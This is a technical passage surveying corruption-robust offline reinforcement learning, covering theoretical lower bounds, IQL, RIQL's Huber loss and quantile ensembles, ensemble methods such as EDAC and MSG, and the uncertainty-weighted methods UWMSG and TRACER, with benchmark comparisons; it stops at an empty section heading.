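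Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, each with its own feature, so d = 100. At least one pair makes up no more than 1% of the log, however the data were collected. An adversary who controls 0.1% of all rows can therefore corrupt a tenth of that pair's rows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can raise the pair's average reward by about 0.1. Another pair whose true average is 0.05 higher would then look 0.05 worse. The same log could also be clean, with the rare pair truly better. The learner can't distinguish the two cases, so whichever pair it chooses, it loses about 0.05 per step in one of them.

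The unavoidable error here grows with the dimension d, unlike in many robust estimation problems. A learner has to estimate many quantities from one dataset, and the adversary can concentrate on the quantity with the least data. Zhang and colleagues note that, in the worst case, robustness becomes impossible once d reaches 1/c. At the benchmark's corruption rate of 0.3, four features are enough to reach that limit, although the benchmark's attacks are much milder than the worst case.

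The loss doesn't always grow polynomially with d. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, first released in December 2025, study problems in which only k of the d features matter and the learner doesn't know which. The log may contain fewer trajectories than features. With enough data, their method's loss grows with √(k · c) instead. This is consistent with the lower bound, because every feature matters in the 100-pair example.

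The usual form of pessimism, which subtracts a safety margin from the value of every state-action pair during value iteration, does not work in this setting. When the relevant features are unknown, the margin has to cover the worst choice of features separately at each pair, so it becomes far too large. Tran and colleagues instead fix a policy, estimate its value pessimistically at the starting state alone, and then improve the policy. However, their main result relies on a regression method that is too slow for large problems. With a faster method, the result depends on the fourth root of c instead of the square root, so at c = 0.01 the factor is 0.32 instead of 0.1. Even with the faster method, another step in the algorithm has no known efficient solution.

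Zhang and colleagues also give algorithms with upper bounds on the loss. When the log covers all directions of the feature space well, the bound grows in proportion to c, and the algorithm doesn't need c as an input. When the log covers only what one good policy would do, the bound grows with √c, and the algorithm does need c. At c = 0.01, the two factors are 0.01 and 0.1. Yang and colleagues point out that their bound for IQL also grows with √c if each corrupted row adds at most 1 to ζ. Zhang and colleagues' adversary has no such limit, so the two results match only for mild changes. The IQL theorem, however, allows small errors in every row, which Zhang and colleagues would have to count as c = 1. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) finds the same √c dependence for several agents that learn from human preferences, and lists as an open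 question whether weaker coverage makes the larger loss unavoidable.

An algorithm needs to know c when coverage is poor. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions, A and B. Suppose 10 rows of a 1,000-row log record action A, each with a reward of 1, and the other 990 record action B, with an average reward of 0.5. If the log is clean, A is the better choice. But an adversary who controls 1% of the rows could have produced the same log by changing A's rewards from 0 to 1. An algorithm that reliably learns the best action from clean data has to choose A here, so it gets no reward if those rows are corrupted. An online learner could check A's reward by trying it a few more times.

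IQL has no setting for c, and this example shows the downside of its tolerance. Its policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the action's frequency in the log times its exponential weight. With β = 3, A's weight is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times B's, so IQL chooses A about 4% of the time. The table compares the average reward of several policies in the two cases.

| Policy | Chooses A | Reward if the log is clean | Reward if A's rows are forged |
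| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| IQL, β = 10 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| IQL, β = 3 | 4% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Always B | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With β = 3, the forgery barely hurts IQL, but IQL also gains almost nothing from A when A is truly better. The larger β that Kostrikov and colleagues use for AntMaze recovers most of that gain but removes most of the protection.

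## Why do corrupted next states upset value learning, and how can it be repaired?

IQL performs poorly when next states are corrupted, and on Hopper it scores far below behaviour cloning. Yang and colleagues link this failure to extreme values in the Q targets, and designed RIQL largely to handle them.

### How the error spreads

The damage builds up in a loop:

1. Noise moves the logged s' to a state that the robot never visited, where the V-network has to extrapolate.
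2. The Q target r + γV(s') inherits nearly all of the resulting error. If V(s') is off by 200, the target is off by 198.
3. Under squared loss, a row pulls on the Q-network in proportion to its error. A few extreme rows can outweigh many correct ones and change Q for similar states and actions too.
4. V(s) follows these Q values and then enters the targets of the rows that lead to s, and the error moves one step back along the trajectory.

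Training repeatedly on a corrupted row doesn't average out its error, because the row contains the same false s' every time. Three million training steps with 256 rows each amount to about 1,900 passes over the 402,000 rows of the Hopper log. Only other rows with similar states and actions can outweigh the false s'.

Small average errors also accumulate. With γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 in every target can move the learned values by as much as 100. For comparison, a Hopper policy that earned 3 per step forever would have a value of 300.

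A wrong reward enters the same loop, but the size of its initial error doesn't change during training. At ε = 1, a random reward is at most about 33 away from a true reward of 3. The error from a wrong next state, however, depends on the V-network, which trains on corrupted targets. If V drifts to extreme values, the errors at altered next states can grow with it.

The shape of the value function probably matters as well. On Hopper, two similar postures can have very different values if one leads to a fall, so a modest displacement can change V(s') a lot. This may partly explain why IQL is more robust on HalfCheetah, where a fall doesn't end the episode.

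### Heavy-tailed targets

Kurtosis is a standard measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3 and a uniform one has 1.8. Ten targets, nine at 100 and one at −400, have a kurtosis of 8.1.

Yang and colleagues trained IQL for three million steps on clean and corrupted datasets, then examined the distribution of its Q targets using 2,048 samples. On both Hopper and Walker2d, corrupting next states raised the kurtosis of this distribution far above its level on clean data, while corrupting rewards changed it little. Returns were generally lower where the kurtosis was higher.

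Reward noise leaves the tails almost unchanged partly because the sample pools targets from the whole log. Those targets differ mainly because some states have much higher values than others, by up to a few hundred on Hopper. Random rewards at c = 0.3 add an error with a standard deviation of about 9.5, which is small compared with that spread.

However, a regression loss depends on the errors around each estimate, not on the differences between states. Under reward corruption, about 70% of those errors are zero and the other 30% are spread roughly evenly between −30 and 30. This mixture has a kurtosis of 6, twice that of a normal distribution. Reward corruption therefore also produces fairly heavy-tailed errors, even though the pooled targets look normal, so a loss that is less sensitive to outliers could help there too.

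The kurtosis measurements come from the end of training, after the loop had run many times, so high kurtosis could be partly a symptom of a failed value function. An intervention by Yang and colleagues provides more convincing evidence. When they replaced only the squared loss in IQL with one less sensitive to extreme values, IQL's performance with corrupted next states improved markedly.

### The Huber loss

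The replacement is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For an error x = r + γV(s') − Q(s, a), RIQL uses

- x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ
- |x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a row affects the estimate. When the error x is between −δ and δ, the slope is x/δ. Beyond that range it is 1 or −1, so an error of 500 affects the estimate no more than an error of δ.

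Suppose nine of ten near-identical rows have a target of 100 and the tenth has a target of −400. Squared loss gives their mean, 50. Huber loss with δ = 1 caps the size of the outlier's gradient at 1, so the estimate q settles where the other nine gradients balance it. That happens when 9(100 − q) = 1, so q is about 99.9. If three of the ten targets are −400, squared loss gives −50 and Huber loss still gives 99.6.

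This protection depends on having enough similar rows. If an attacker alters 30% of rows at random and shifts all their targets in the same direction, the false targets form a majority in about 16% of groups of five, compared with about 2% of groups of 20. In those groups, training with the Huber loss moves the value estimate toward the false targets instead of the true ones.

Huber loss was already common in reinforcement learning with clean data, where its benefits are less clear. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 re-evaluation by Johan Ceron and Pablo Castro, in which it did no better than squared loss on MinAtar, a set of small video games. According to its documentation, TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, implements IQL with two Q-networks and smooth L1, a Huber-type loss, by default. A baseline labelled "IQL" may therefore already contain part of RIQL's repair.

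### What the theory guarantees

Yang and colleagues support the change with a result about how well Huber regression recovers the correct Q values when V is held fixed (Lemma 5 in their paper):

max |Q̂(s, a) − (r(s, a) + γE[V(s')])| ≲ N^(−min{ν/(1+ν), 1/2})

Here Q̂ is the fitted estimate, the maximum runs over all state-action pairs, and ≲ omits constants. The number ν > 0 describes the tails of the noise, and the average of |noise|^(1+ν) must be finite. If the noise has finite variance, ν is at least 1 and the error shrinks like 1/√N, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. With heavier tails, such as ν = 0.5, the same improvement takes 1,000 times as much.

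The proof applies a regression theorem by Qiang Sun and colleagues (2020) that treats every state-action pair as a separate unknown. Like the theorem about IQL, it therefore suits small problems better than robot logs, and it gives little insight into how a neural network generalises between similar rows.

The lemma also assumes that the noise in the target averages zero for each state-action pair. The adversarial attack on next states violates this assumption by design, because it always searches for an s' with a lower value. Random noise in the next states can also violate it, for the same reason that it undermines the IQL theorem.

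The ten-row example shows a deeper problem with this assumption. If −400 is a real but rare outcome, the true expected target is 50, and the Huber estimate of 99.9 is badly wrong. The theorem avoids this error by requiring a suitable δ, and in the example any δ of 450 or more gives back the mean. A small, fixed δ works well when the extreme target is false. That is a reasonable assumption on Hopper, because the simulated physics gives the same result each time for the same state and action. In a hospital log, a treatment might help nine patients and seriously harm the tenth, and a loss with a small δ would give that harm almost no weight.

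A worst-case analysis leads to a less favourable conclusion than Lemma 5. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) studies an online setting in which, with some small probability at each step, an adversary can arbitrarily change the next state and reward that the learner observes. The learner divides the data stream into batches and computes a robust estimate of the Q target in each. Its error bound includes a term proportional to the corruption probability that more data can't remove. This is consistent with the offline lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, in which the adversary also causes a loss that persists however large the log is.

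In practice, RIQL still helps when an attack violates the lemma's assumption. Under the adversarial attack on next states, it scores 60.6 on Walker2d and 65.7 on Hopper, while IQL scores about zero on both. However, RIQL's results vary between runs, with a spread of about 21 points on each robot. When Yang and colleagues doubled ε, RIQL scored 66.0 on Walker2d but fell to 29.9 on Hopper.

### From the minimum of two networks to a quantile of five

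The usual implementation of IQL trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates both to fit V and to weight the policy's training examples. Scott Fujimoto and colleagues introduced this technique, called clipped double Q-learning, in 2018 to counter overestimated values, but it also offers some protection against corrupted data.

The Q-networks' estimates tend to differ more on corrupted rows. If two estimates vary normally with a standard deviation of σ, the lower one is on average 0.56σ below their mean. With σ = 1, β = 3 and V unchanged, using the lower estimate alone cuts a row's imitation weight to about a fifth. Rows with similar estimates keep nearly their full weight. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Hopper and Walker2d, IQL with a single Q-network did clearly worse than the two-network version in most corruption settings.

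The exception was corrupted next states, where the single network did better and the two-network version's average Q on Hopper diverged towards large negative values. Heavy-tailed targets make the networks' estimates differ widely, so the minimum is far below the mean. V is trained on this low estimate and then used in the targets for earlier states, where taking the minimum again lowers the estimate further. If the networks' estimates typically have a spread of σ = 5, each step lowers the value by about 2.8. The total over a long trajectory approaches 280, which would cancel nearly all of a true value of 300 (ignoring the upward pull of expectile regression).

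RIQL trains K networks and uses the α-quantile of their estimates. It sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and takes the value at position α(K − 1) + 1, interpolating if the position isn't a whole number. Suppose five networks output 100, 220, 240, 250 and 260, with a mean of 214. The last column assumes normally distributed estimates.

| α, with K = 5 | Position | Value in the example | Average distance below the mean |
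| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the minimum) | 1 | 100 | 1.16σ |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 100 + 0.4 × 120 = 148 | 0.90σ |
| 0.25 | 2 | 220 | 0.50σ |
| 0.5 (the median) | 3 | 240 | 0 |

With K = 2 and α = 0, the rule reduces to clipped double Q-learning, which takes the minimum of two networks. With five networks, the quantile is slightly less pessimistic than that minimum at α = 0.25, but considerably more pessimistic at α = 0.1.

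The settings that Yang and colleagues chose for random next-state noise are consistent with this explanation. All three give a smaller average penalty than the minimum of two, and on Hopper, where the minimum had failed badly, they used the median, which gives no penalty on average. But they found α = 0.1 best for mixed corruption, which also includes corrupted next states. Perhaps the Huber loss reduces the disagreement enough to make a stronger penalty safe.

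At each training step, RIQL fits V to the quantile of the Q estimates by expectile regression, fits every Q-network to the same target r + γV(s') with the Huber loss, and trains the policy by weighted imitation, using the quantile to compute the advantage. Rows with uncertain values therefore lower V and count for less in the policy. RIQL uses disagreement among the Q-networks to discount rows in the log, whereas EDAC and MSG use it mainly to discourage actions missing from the log.

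RIQL takes slightly more training time than IQL. In Yang and colleagues' timings on Hopper, 1,000 training steps took 9.2 seconds for RIQL and 8.7 for IQL, compared with 14.1 for EDAC and 22.8 for CQL.

### Normalising the states

Before training, RIQL subtracts the mean from each state dimension and divides by the standard deviation. It computes both statistics over all logged states and next states together, because either may be corrupted.

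Joint velocities in a robot's state usually vary over a wider range than joint angles. Noise of one standard deviation is therefore larger in raw units for the velocities, and a network with unscaled inputs may respond too strongly to it. Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it directly. They note that normalisation improved IQL in most of their corruption settings, although earlier work found it had little benefit on clean offline data.

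Corruption at the benchmark level barely changes the statistics. Uniform noise of up to one standard deviation in 30% of next states raises the pooled standard deviation by only about 2.5%. An attacker who could make changes of any size could distort it with a few enormous values, and the method would then need a more robust measure of scale.

### How much RIQL gains

With random noise in the next states, RIQL raises IQL's score from 17.7 to 78.2 on Walker2d, from 1.3 to 51.5 on Hopper and from 36.7 to 43.1 on HalfCheetah. A separate group, He, Ye and colleagues (2025), has since trained both algorithms on logs corrupted in the same way. Their paper, *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, studies policies that train on a log and then continue learning online. Their scores after two million steps, before the online stage, can be used to check the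 original results. The table shows averages over the three robots, with IQL first and RIQL second.

| Corrupted component | Yang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | 33.5 → 39.4 | 35.3 → 43.4 |
| Action | 63.3 → 72.7 | 67.0 → 68.4 |
| Reward | 59.1 → 70.5 | 58.1 → 66.1 |
| Next state | 18.6 → 57.6 | 17.6 → 55.5 |

With corrupted next states, the two groups report similar results: RIQL gains 39 points in one set of runs and 38 in the other. Under action corruption, RIQL's gain almost disappears in the second set, and on Hopper IQL scores 93.4 to RIQL's 75.9. RIQL's main benefit therefore seems reliable, but its smaller advantages depend on which group ran the experiments.

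Yang and colleagues also removed RIQL's components one at a time on Walker2d and Hopper. Under mixed corruption at a rate of 0.2, each removal lowered the average score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. They repeated the test with one kind of corruption at a time:

| Component | Where it helps most |
| --- | --- |
| Normalisation | All four kinds of corruption |
| Quantile estimate | States and actions |
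| Huber loss | Rewards and next states |

The Huber loss acts on the error in the target, so it makes sense that it helps most when the reward or next state is wrong. Its benefit under reward corruption also fits the earlier calculation that reward errors are heavy-tailed even when the pooled targets are not. Yang and colleagues used the minimum of two networks in the version without the quantile, so comparing the two versions measures only what the quantile adds to IQL's existing pessimism.

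### A contradiction about δ

The loss in RIQL's formula resembles absolute error when δ is small, because the quadratic part covers only errors up to δ. Yang and colleagues describe the opposite in their appendix, saying that a δ near zero makes the loss similar to squared error. They report that δ = 0.1 performed most like IQL, and that larger values were more robust to heavy tails until performance dipped slightly at 3.

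A different convention for writing the Huber loss doesn't resolve this. *IPD* (2026), which uses a Huber version of expectile regression to fit V, gives the more usual form: x²/2 up to δ and δ(|x| − δ/2) beyond it. That is RIQL's formula multiplied by δ, so both forms have the same boundary and minimum, and a small δ makes either one resemble absolute error. He and colleagues reprint RIQL's version unchanged.

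The tuned settings for random noise fit the appendix better than the formula. Yang and colleagues chose δ = 0.1 for corrupted states on all three robots, and values between 1 and 3 for corrupted rewards and next states. If the formula is right, they chose the loss closest to squared error for the corruptions where resistance to outliers helped most. The code might use δ in an inverted form, which would explain the pattern. Or the formula may be right and the appendix's interpretation of the results wrong. All the values tested, from 0.1 to 3, are tiny compared with Hopper targets in the hundreds, so under the formula every one would give a loss close to absolute error. The differences in their results could then come from how quickly training converges.

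The README that Yang, Zhong and colleagues published with their code lists the commands and default corruption settings but doesn't define δ, so anyone reusing the tuned values should first check how the training script computes the loss. The uncertainty leaves the reported scores unchanged but makes it less clear what they show about how strongly the loss should limit outliers.

### What RIQL does not repair

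RIQL gains little when the states are wrong. With random state noise, it beats IQL by 5.9 points on HalfCheetah, 10.4 on Hopper and 1.2 on Walker2d. The Huber loss protects against wrong targets, but this noise corrupts the state and leaves the target correct. RIQL still trains the policy with a weighted squared error, so it has no special protection against learning to take an action in the wrong state unless the Q-networks disagree about that sample.

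He and colleagues found another side effect in the policy. They sampled 5,000 actions from policies trained on Hopper logs and measured their kurtosis. It was about 0.3 for IQL on clean data, presumably measured relative to a normal distribution, since raw kurtosis can't be below 1. Corruption raised the kurtosis, and RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's.

They attribute this to the weighted imitation, through which the policy inherits the heavy tails of the Q targets. Their results fit that explanation poorly. RIQL reduces the tails of the Q function yet has the more heavy-tailed policy, and the effect is especially strong with corrupted rewards, even though the pooled Q targets are then almost normal. The exponential weighting may be a more likely cause, because it can turn moderate value errors into very uneven weights on the logged actions.

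Heavy tails do little harm in the offline tests, where the policy takes its most probable action, but they matter when it has to explore. When He and colleagues continued training online and corrupted half of the new data, RIQL's Hopper score with corrupted states fell from 78.3 to 29.2. In that setting, a different way of training the policy worked better only under state corruption. This method gives a logged action less weight when its Q is far from V in either direction, so an action with a suspiciously high value no longer gets the most weight.

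## Why do ensemble methods fail, and can their uncertainty detect corrupted data?

RIQL gets part of its robustness from disagreement among its Q-networks. EDAC and MSG rely on disagreement even more, yet both score close to zero when states or next states are corrupted. Two later methods, UWMSG and TRACER, use uncertainty as RIQL does, to give less weight to data that seems corrupted. How well they work depends on whether corrupted data is actually more uncertain than clean data.

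### How disagreement becomes pessimism

Suppose five Q-networks each estimate the value of two actions in the same Hopper state.

| Action | Five estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum (EDAC) | Mean − 4 × standard deviation (MSG) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logged | 248, 249, 250, 251, 252 | 250 | 1.4 | 248 | 244 |
| Unfamiliar | 150, 220, 300, 360, 420 | 290 | 96 | 150 | −95 |

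A learner that used the mean would choose the unfamiliar action. Both ensemble methods choose the logged one.

EDAC's pessimism grows with the number of networks. If their estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the minimum of 10 is on average 1.5σ below the mean, and the minimum of 50 is 2.2σ below it. Near a logged action, though, the networks may all slope the same way, so a small change in the action raises every estimate, including the lowest. An and colleagues therefore added a term that pushes the slopes in different directions, so any step away from the logged action is likely to lower at least one estimate.

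Ghasemipour and colleagues gave each MSG network its own target, r + γQᵢ(s', π(s')), after finding that pessimistic targets shared by all networks can turn the penalty for disagreement into a bonus. They analysed very wide networks with a shared target of the mean minus the standard deviation. This method measures the networks' disagreement at one step and then propagates it back through the logged data, which can change its sign. With separate targets, the method propagates the networks' differences back before measuring the disagreement, so the penalty can't be negative. In 221 of 1,000 simulations of a small random problem, the shared version gave a bonus to at least one action.

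The separate targets work very well on clean data. With 64 networks, MSG scored 73 and 71 on the two large AntMaze datasets, compared with 40 and 48 for IQL and about 15 for CQL.

CQL reaches its pessimism without an ensemble. In a problem small enough to store every value in a table, setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = average Q target − α · (π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) − 1)

where π_b is the behaviour policy and the squared error carries the usual factor of one half. If the policy chooses an action four times as often as the log does, its value falls by 3α. If the policy chooses it half as often, its value rises by α/2. The penalty depends on how common an action is in the log, and not on whether several networks agree about it.

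### Why the ensembles collapse

All the networks in an ensemble train on the same dataset. If a common type of record contains false entries, every network fits them, and their value estimates can be wrong but close to one another. The ensemble then applies little pessimism to these wrong estimates.

The policy probably makes this worse, because nothing in either method makes it copy logged actions. IQL also collapsed when Yang and colleagues gave it a policy step that maximises Q. A maximising policy tends to select actions with inflated values, and pessimism protects it only if the networks' estimates for those actions differ. Corrupted states may weaken this protection further, because they add postures the robot never reached to the training data, paired with outcomes from other postures.

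EDAC probably also fails because it repeatedly takes the minimum of its networks' value estimates. Yang and colleagues saw this drive IQL's values steadily down when next states were corrupted, even though IQL takes the minimum of only two networks. With 10 networks and the same spread, each minimum lowers the target nearly three times as much. They don't plot EDAC's values, so it is an inference that EDAC collapses the same way. The minimum also can't fully explain why ensemble methods fail, because MSG keeps it out of its targets and still averages only 7 with noisy next states.

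EDAC's diversity term doesn't seem to cause its failure. Ye and colleagues also tested SAC-N, the plain ensemble that EDAC builds on. Over their 12 corrupted settings, SAC-N's average return was 607 and EDAC's was 630. Both scored over 7,000 on HalfCheetah with random rewards but little in the other settings.

In some of these runs, EDAC and SAC-N improved at first and then got sharply worse. Ye and colleagues suggest that the damage builds up over time through temporal-difference learning. Stopping early might therefore have saved some policies, but someone with only a corrupted log has no simulator scores to show when performance starts to drop.

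CQL does better than either ensemble when states or rewards are noisy, perhaps because its penalty still works when the networks' agreement has become misleading. But false next states can corrupt its Q targets just as easily. Its penalty also raises the value of false logged actions, which may be why strong action noise hurts it so much.

MSG's scores may understate what the method can do. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG can need a CQL-like penalty when small deviations are harmful, citing Hopper and Walker2d as examples. The loss Ye and colleagues give for their version of MSG omits this penalty.

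### Why random action noise spares EDAC

With random noise in the actions, EDAC scores 47.4 on HalfCheetah, 83.2 on Walker2d and 100.8 on Hopper. None of the papers tests why, but the way EDAC trains its policy may explain these scores.

A row with a false action still has a true state, reward and next state, so its Q target is sound but attached to a slightly wrong action. Suppose the true value of an action a in some state is 250 − 10(a − a*)², where a* is the best action and actions are measured in standard deviations. If the log covers actions evenly, uniform noise of up to one standard deviation lowers the average target recorded for a false action by 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3, wherever that action lies. With 30% of rows altered, the fitted curve is about 1 point lower everywhere, but its peak is still at a*. EDAC looks for that peak and never copies the false actions.

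The calculation fails at the edges of the logged range. Larger noise puts more false actions beyond those edges and pairs them with good outcomes, which would make extreme torques look safe. This could explain why EDAC's score falls sharply on Hopper when ε doubles. The adversarial attack also breaks the symmetry, but by moving actions consistently towards low values. This can shift the peak, which is consistent with EDAC's much lower scores under that attack.

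MSG also trains its policy on Q estimates, but under random action noise it scores only 25.3 on Walker2d and 37.6 on Hopper. On HalfCheetah it scores 52.0, more than EDAC. So the explanation is incomplete unless MSG was already weak on Walker2d and Hopper without the noise, which is plausible because it lacks the penalty.

### Weighting rows by their uncertainty

EDAC and MSG measure disagreement at the action the policy proposes, which may not be in the log. Ye and colleagues instead measure it at the logged state and action, and use it to give that row less weight when training the Q-networks. Their practical method, uncertainty-weighted MSG (UWMSG), adds these weights to MSG and keeps its penalty on unfamiliar actions.

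An older method, UWAC, also divides each row's error by an uncertainty, but it measures that uncertainty at the next state and the action the policy would take there. UWAC therefore gives less weight to targets that depend on unfamiliar actions, and does not measure the uncertainty of the logged action.

Ye and colleagues start with a regression problem. Row i has a state-action pair zᵢ and a target yᵢ, which is the true value plus ordinary noise plus a corruption ζᵢ. They fit a function f by minimising

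Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − yᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where

σᵢ² = max(1, Uᵢ/α)

Uᵢ = max over f, f' of |f(zᵢ) − f'(zᵢ)| / √(λ + Σⱼ (f(zⱼ) − f'(zⱼ))²/σⱼ²)

Here α is a tuning constant, unrelated to the α in CQL, and λ stabilises the ratio. The uncertainty Uᵢ measures how much two functions can differ at row i while nearly agreeing on the rest of the log. If many rows resemble row i, the functions must nearly agree there too, so Uᵢ is small.

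The definition is circular, because each uncertainty depends on all the weights. Ye and colleagues start with every σᵢ² at 1, recompute them all together in each pass, and stop after a pass in which none more than doubles. The table shows this calculation for a log in which each state-action pair has its own value, with α = 0.1 and λ ignored.

| Copies of the pair | σ² after pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Final weight, 1/σ² |
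| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 56 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These weights matter only when one set of parameters has to fit all the rows, as in a neural network. Fitting an isolated false row can then distort the values of other pairs. If each pair's value were learned separately, the weights would change nothing, because every copy of a pair gets the same weight and the average stays the same.

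### Why the weights cap the damage

The argument for the cap compares the fitted function with the true one, in units where no value exceeds 1.

1. In an unweighted fit, row i can add its fitting error times |ζᵢ| to the total squared error. The fitting error may be as large as 1, so corruption can add an amount of order ζ, the sum of all the |ζᵢ|. The square root of the total error then grows with √ζ.
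2. In the weighted fit, the contribution is the fitting error times |ζᵢ|/σᵢ². The definition of σᵢ² keeps the fitting error divided by σᵢ² below 2α√(λ + L), where L is the total weighted squared error. The 2 allows for stopping the passes early.
3. Adding up the rows limits the corruption's contribution to 2αζ√(λ + L). Solving for L shows that √L is at most of order αζ + √(ln N), where N measures the size of the function class.
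4. Choosing α in proportion to 1/ζ keeps αζ constant, however large ζ is.

The full algorithm applies this regression at each step of an episode, working backwards from the end, and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the values. For linear problems with d features, n episodes of length H and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, Ye and colleagues bound the loss by

d^(3/2) · H/√n + dζ/n

leaving out constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can improve the order of the second term in the worst case. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and ζ = 100, that term is 0.1, or a tenth of the largest possible return. The earlier bound of Zhang and colleagues, d√(ζ/n), gives 1 for the same numbers, which says nothing.

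This result requires a log that covers every direction of the feature space reasonably well, which is a stronger requirement than covering one good policy. The proof implies that, with such a log, every weight equals 1 if ζ is below roughly H√(n · ln N/d), so the method reduces to an unweighted fit. In that range, the first term of the bound exceeds the damage from the corruption, so weighting matters only when the corruption is heavier.

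The benchmark's corruption is heavier still. If 30% of rewards change sign in a log of episodes that all earn the maximum, ζ is about 0.6n. The term dζ/n is then about 0.6d, which is more than the largest possible return even with only two features.

### What UWMSG does in practice

Uᵢ can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so UWMSG approximates it with the standard deviation of 10 Q-networks' predictions at the logged state and action. Ye and colleagues justify this with a linear calculation in which the variance of the fitted value equals the squared uncertainty. They compute the weight from the current networks instead of repeating the passes.

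Their paper gives two formulas for σ. The main text sets σ² to the standard deviation, with a minimum of 1. The appendix sets σ to the standard deviation times a constant μ, clipped to between 1 and 10. For a standard deviation of 10 and μ = 0.5, the weight is 1/10 under the first formula and 1/25 under the second. The experiments probably used the appendix formula, because its constants match the published settings.

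UWMSG beat MSG in all 12 of Ye and colleagues' settings, which covered corrupted rewards and next states. Its average return was 2,212.8, 104% higher than MSG's 1,083.6. But these averages use raw returns, which can be several times as large on HalfCheetah as on Hopper, so HalfCheetah can have more influence on the result.

| Robot | MSG | UWMSG | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 1,177 | 3,471 | 195% |
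| Walker2d | 943 | 1,712 | 81% |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,455 | 29% |

HalfCheetah accounts for about two-thirds of the total improvement. In one HalfCheetah setting, MSG averaged 4,340 with a standard deviation of 3,959 across 10 runs, so some of the gain comes from avoiding failed runs. Ye and colleagues also chose μ from five values separately for each setting, while MSG has no such constant to tune.

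In the RIQL paper's rerun with all four components, UWMSG's average of 34.0 under random corruption was exactly twice MSG's, so the relative gain held up well. But it was still well below the averages of IQL and RIQL. Yang, Wang and colleagues obtained a lower average for UWMSG, but their separate scores show where the weights help. These are averages over the three robots:

| Corrupted component | MSG, random | UWMSG, random | MSG, adversarial | UWMSG, adversarial |
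| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | 2.1 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Action | 38.3 | 47.0 | 21.9 | 23.3 |
| Reward | 20.3 | 52.8 | 26.6 | 36.4 |
| Next state | 7.2 | 3.1 | −0.3 | 2.5 |

Most of UWMSG's improvement over MSG comes from corrupted rewards. With corrupted next states, which UWMSG was meant to handle, it does no better than MSG under random noise and scores almost nothing under attack. On Hopper with random next-state noise, Ye and colleagues corrupted 10% of rows at ε = 0.5 and UWMSG earned 2,116, equivalent to a normalised score of about 66. Yang, Wang and colleagues corrupted 30% at ε = 1 and report a score of 6.1. When all four components were corrupted at a rate of 0.3, the weights gave no benefit, with UWMSG averaging 7.1 and MSG 7.5.

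A plausible reason is that a weight only controls how closely the networks fit a row. It doesn't correct that row's target, and UWMSG still trains its policy to maximise the resulting Q estimates.

### TRACER

TRACER, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, builds on RIQL instead of MSG. It keeps RIQL's weighted imitation, Huber loss and quantile across five networks, but each network outputs 32 samples from a distribution of possible returns instead of a single value.

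Three more networks try to reconstruct parts of the row. One predicts the state from the action, reward and return distribution, another predicts the reward from the state, action and return distribution, and the last predicts the action from everything else, including the next state. Training on these predictions, which Yang, Wang and colleagues derive from variational Bayesian inference, has two parts:

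- The first part pulls each prediction towards the logged entry.
- The second part puts the prediction in place of the logged entry and pulls the resulting return distribution towards the original one.

Suppose one row records full torque while rows with similar states and returns record half torque. The predicted action should then be close to half torque, and the second part discourages the network from giving the false entry a very different value. The next state has no reconstruction network of its own and affects the values mainly through the temporal-difference target.

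TRACER then estimates the entropy of each return distribution, a measure of its spread, and multiplies the reconstruction losses by 1/exp(entropy). For a uniform distribution of width w, exp(entropy) is w, so doubling the width halves the weight. In the published equations, this weight applies only to the reconstruction losses, so the temporal-difference and policy losses still use every row without it.

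| Corruption, c = 0.3 | IQL | RIQL | TRACER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One component, random | 43.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| One component, adversarial | 33.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| All four components | 18.3 | 20.3 | 24.5 |

When only one component of the data is corrupted, TRACER's lead over RIQL is smaller than the differences between the results different laboratories get with the same method. Yang, Wang and colleagues report that TRACER beats RIQL in 18 of 24 settings, but two of those 18 are ties. Nearly all of the gain comes from settings with corrupted states or adversarially corrupted actions. When rewards or next states are corrupted, the two methods' average scores are within about a point of each other.

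TRACER's lead is more convincing under mixed corruption, where it has the higher average on all three robots whether the corruption is random or adversarial, though its margin on Hopper is only 0.1 in the adversarial case. With mixed corruption at a rate of 0.1 on Hopper, TRACER scored 79.6 and RIQL 43.9. RIQL's score rose to 55.9 at a rate of 0.2, which suggests its result at 0.1 was unluckily low.

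TRACER also did much better than RIQL on two medium-expert logs with mixed random corruption, scoring 47.0 against 23.6 on Walker2d and 55.5 against 3.9 on Hopper. The comparison leaves out behaviour cloning, which might have matched or beaten both, since it averaged about 70 on medium-expert logs when only one component was noisy.

In an ablation on Walker2d with mixed corruption, RIQL with only return distributions added did worse than full TRACER, which suggests that the reconstruction step helps. Because of its extra networks and samples, TRACER takes 19.4 seconds per 1,000 training steps, about twice as long as RIQL.

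### Can uncertainty tell which rows are wrong?

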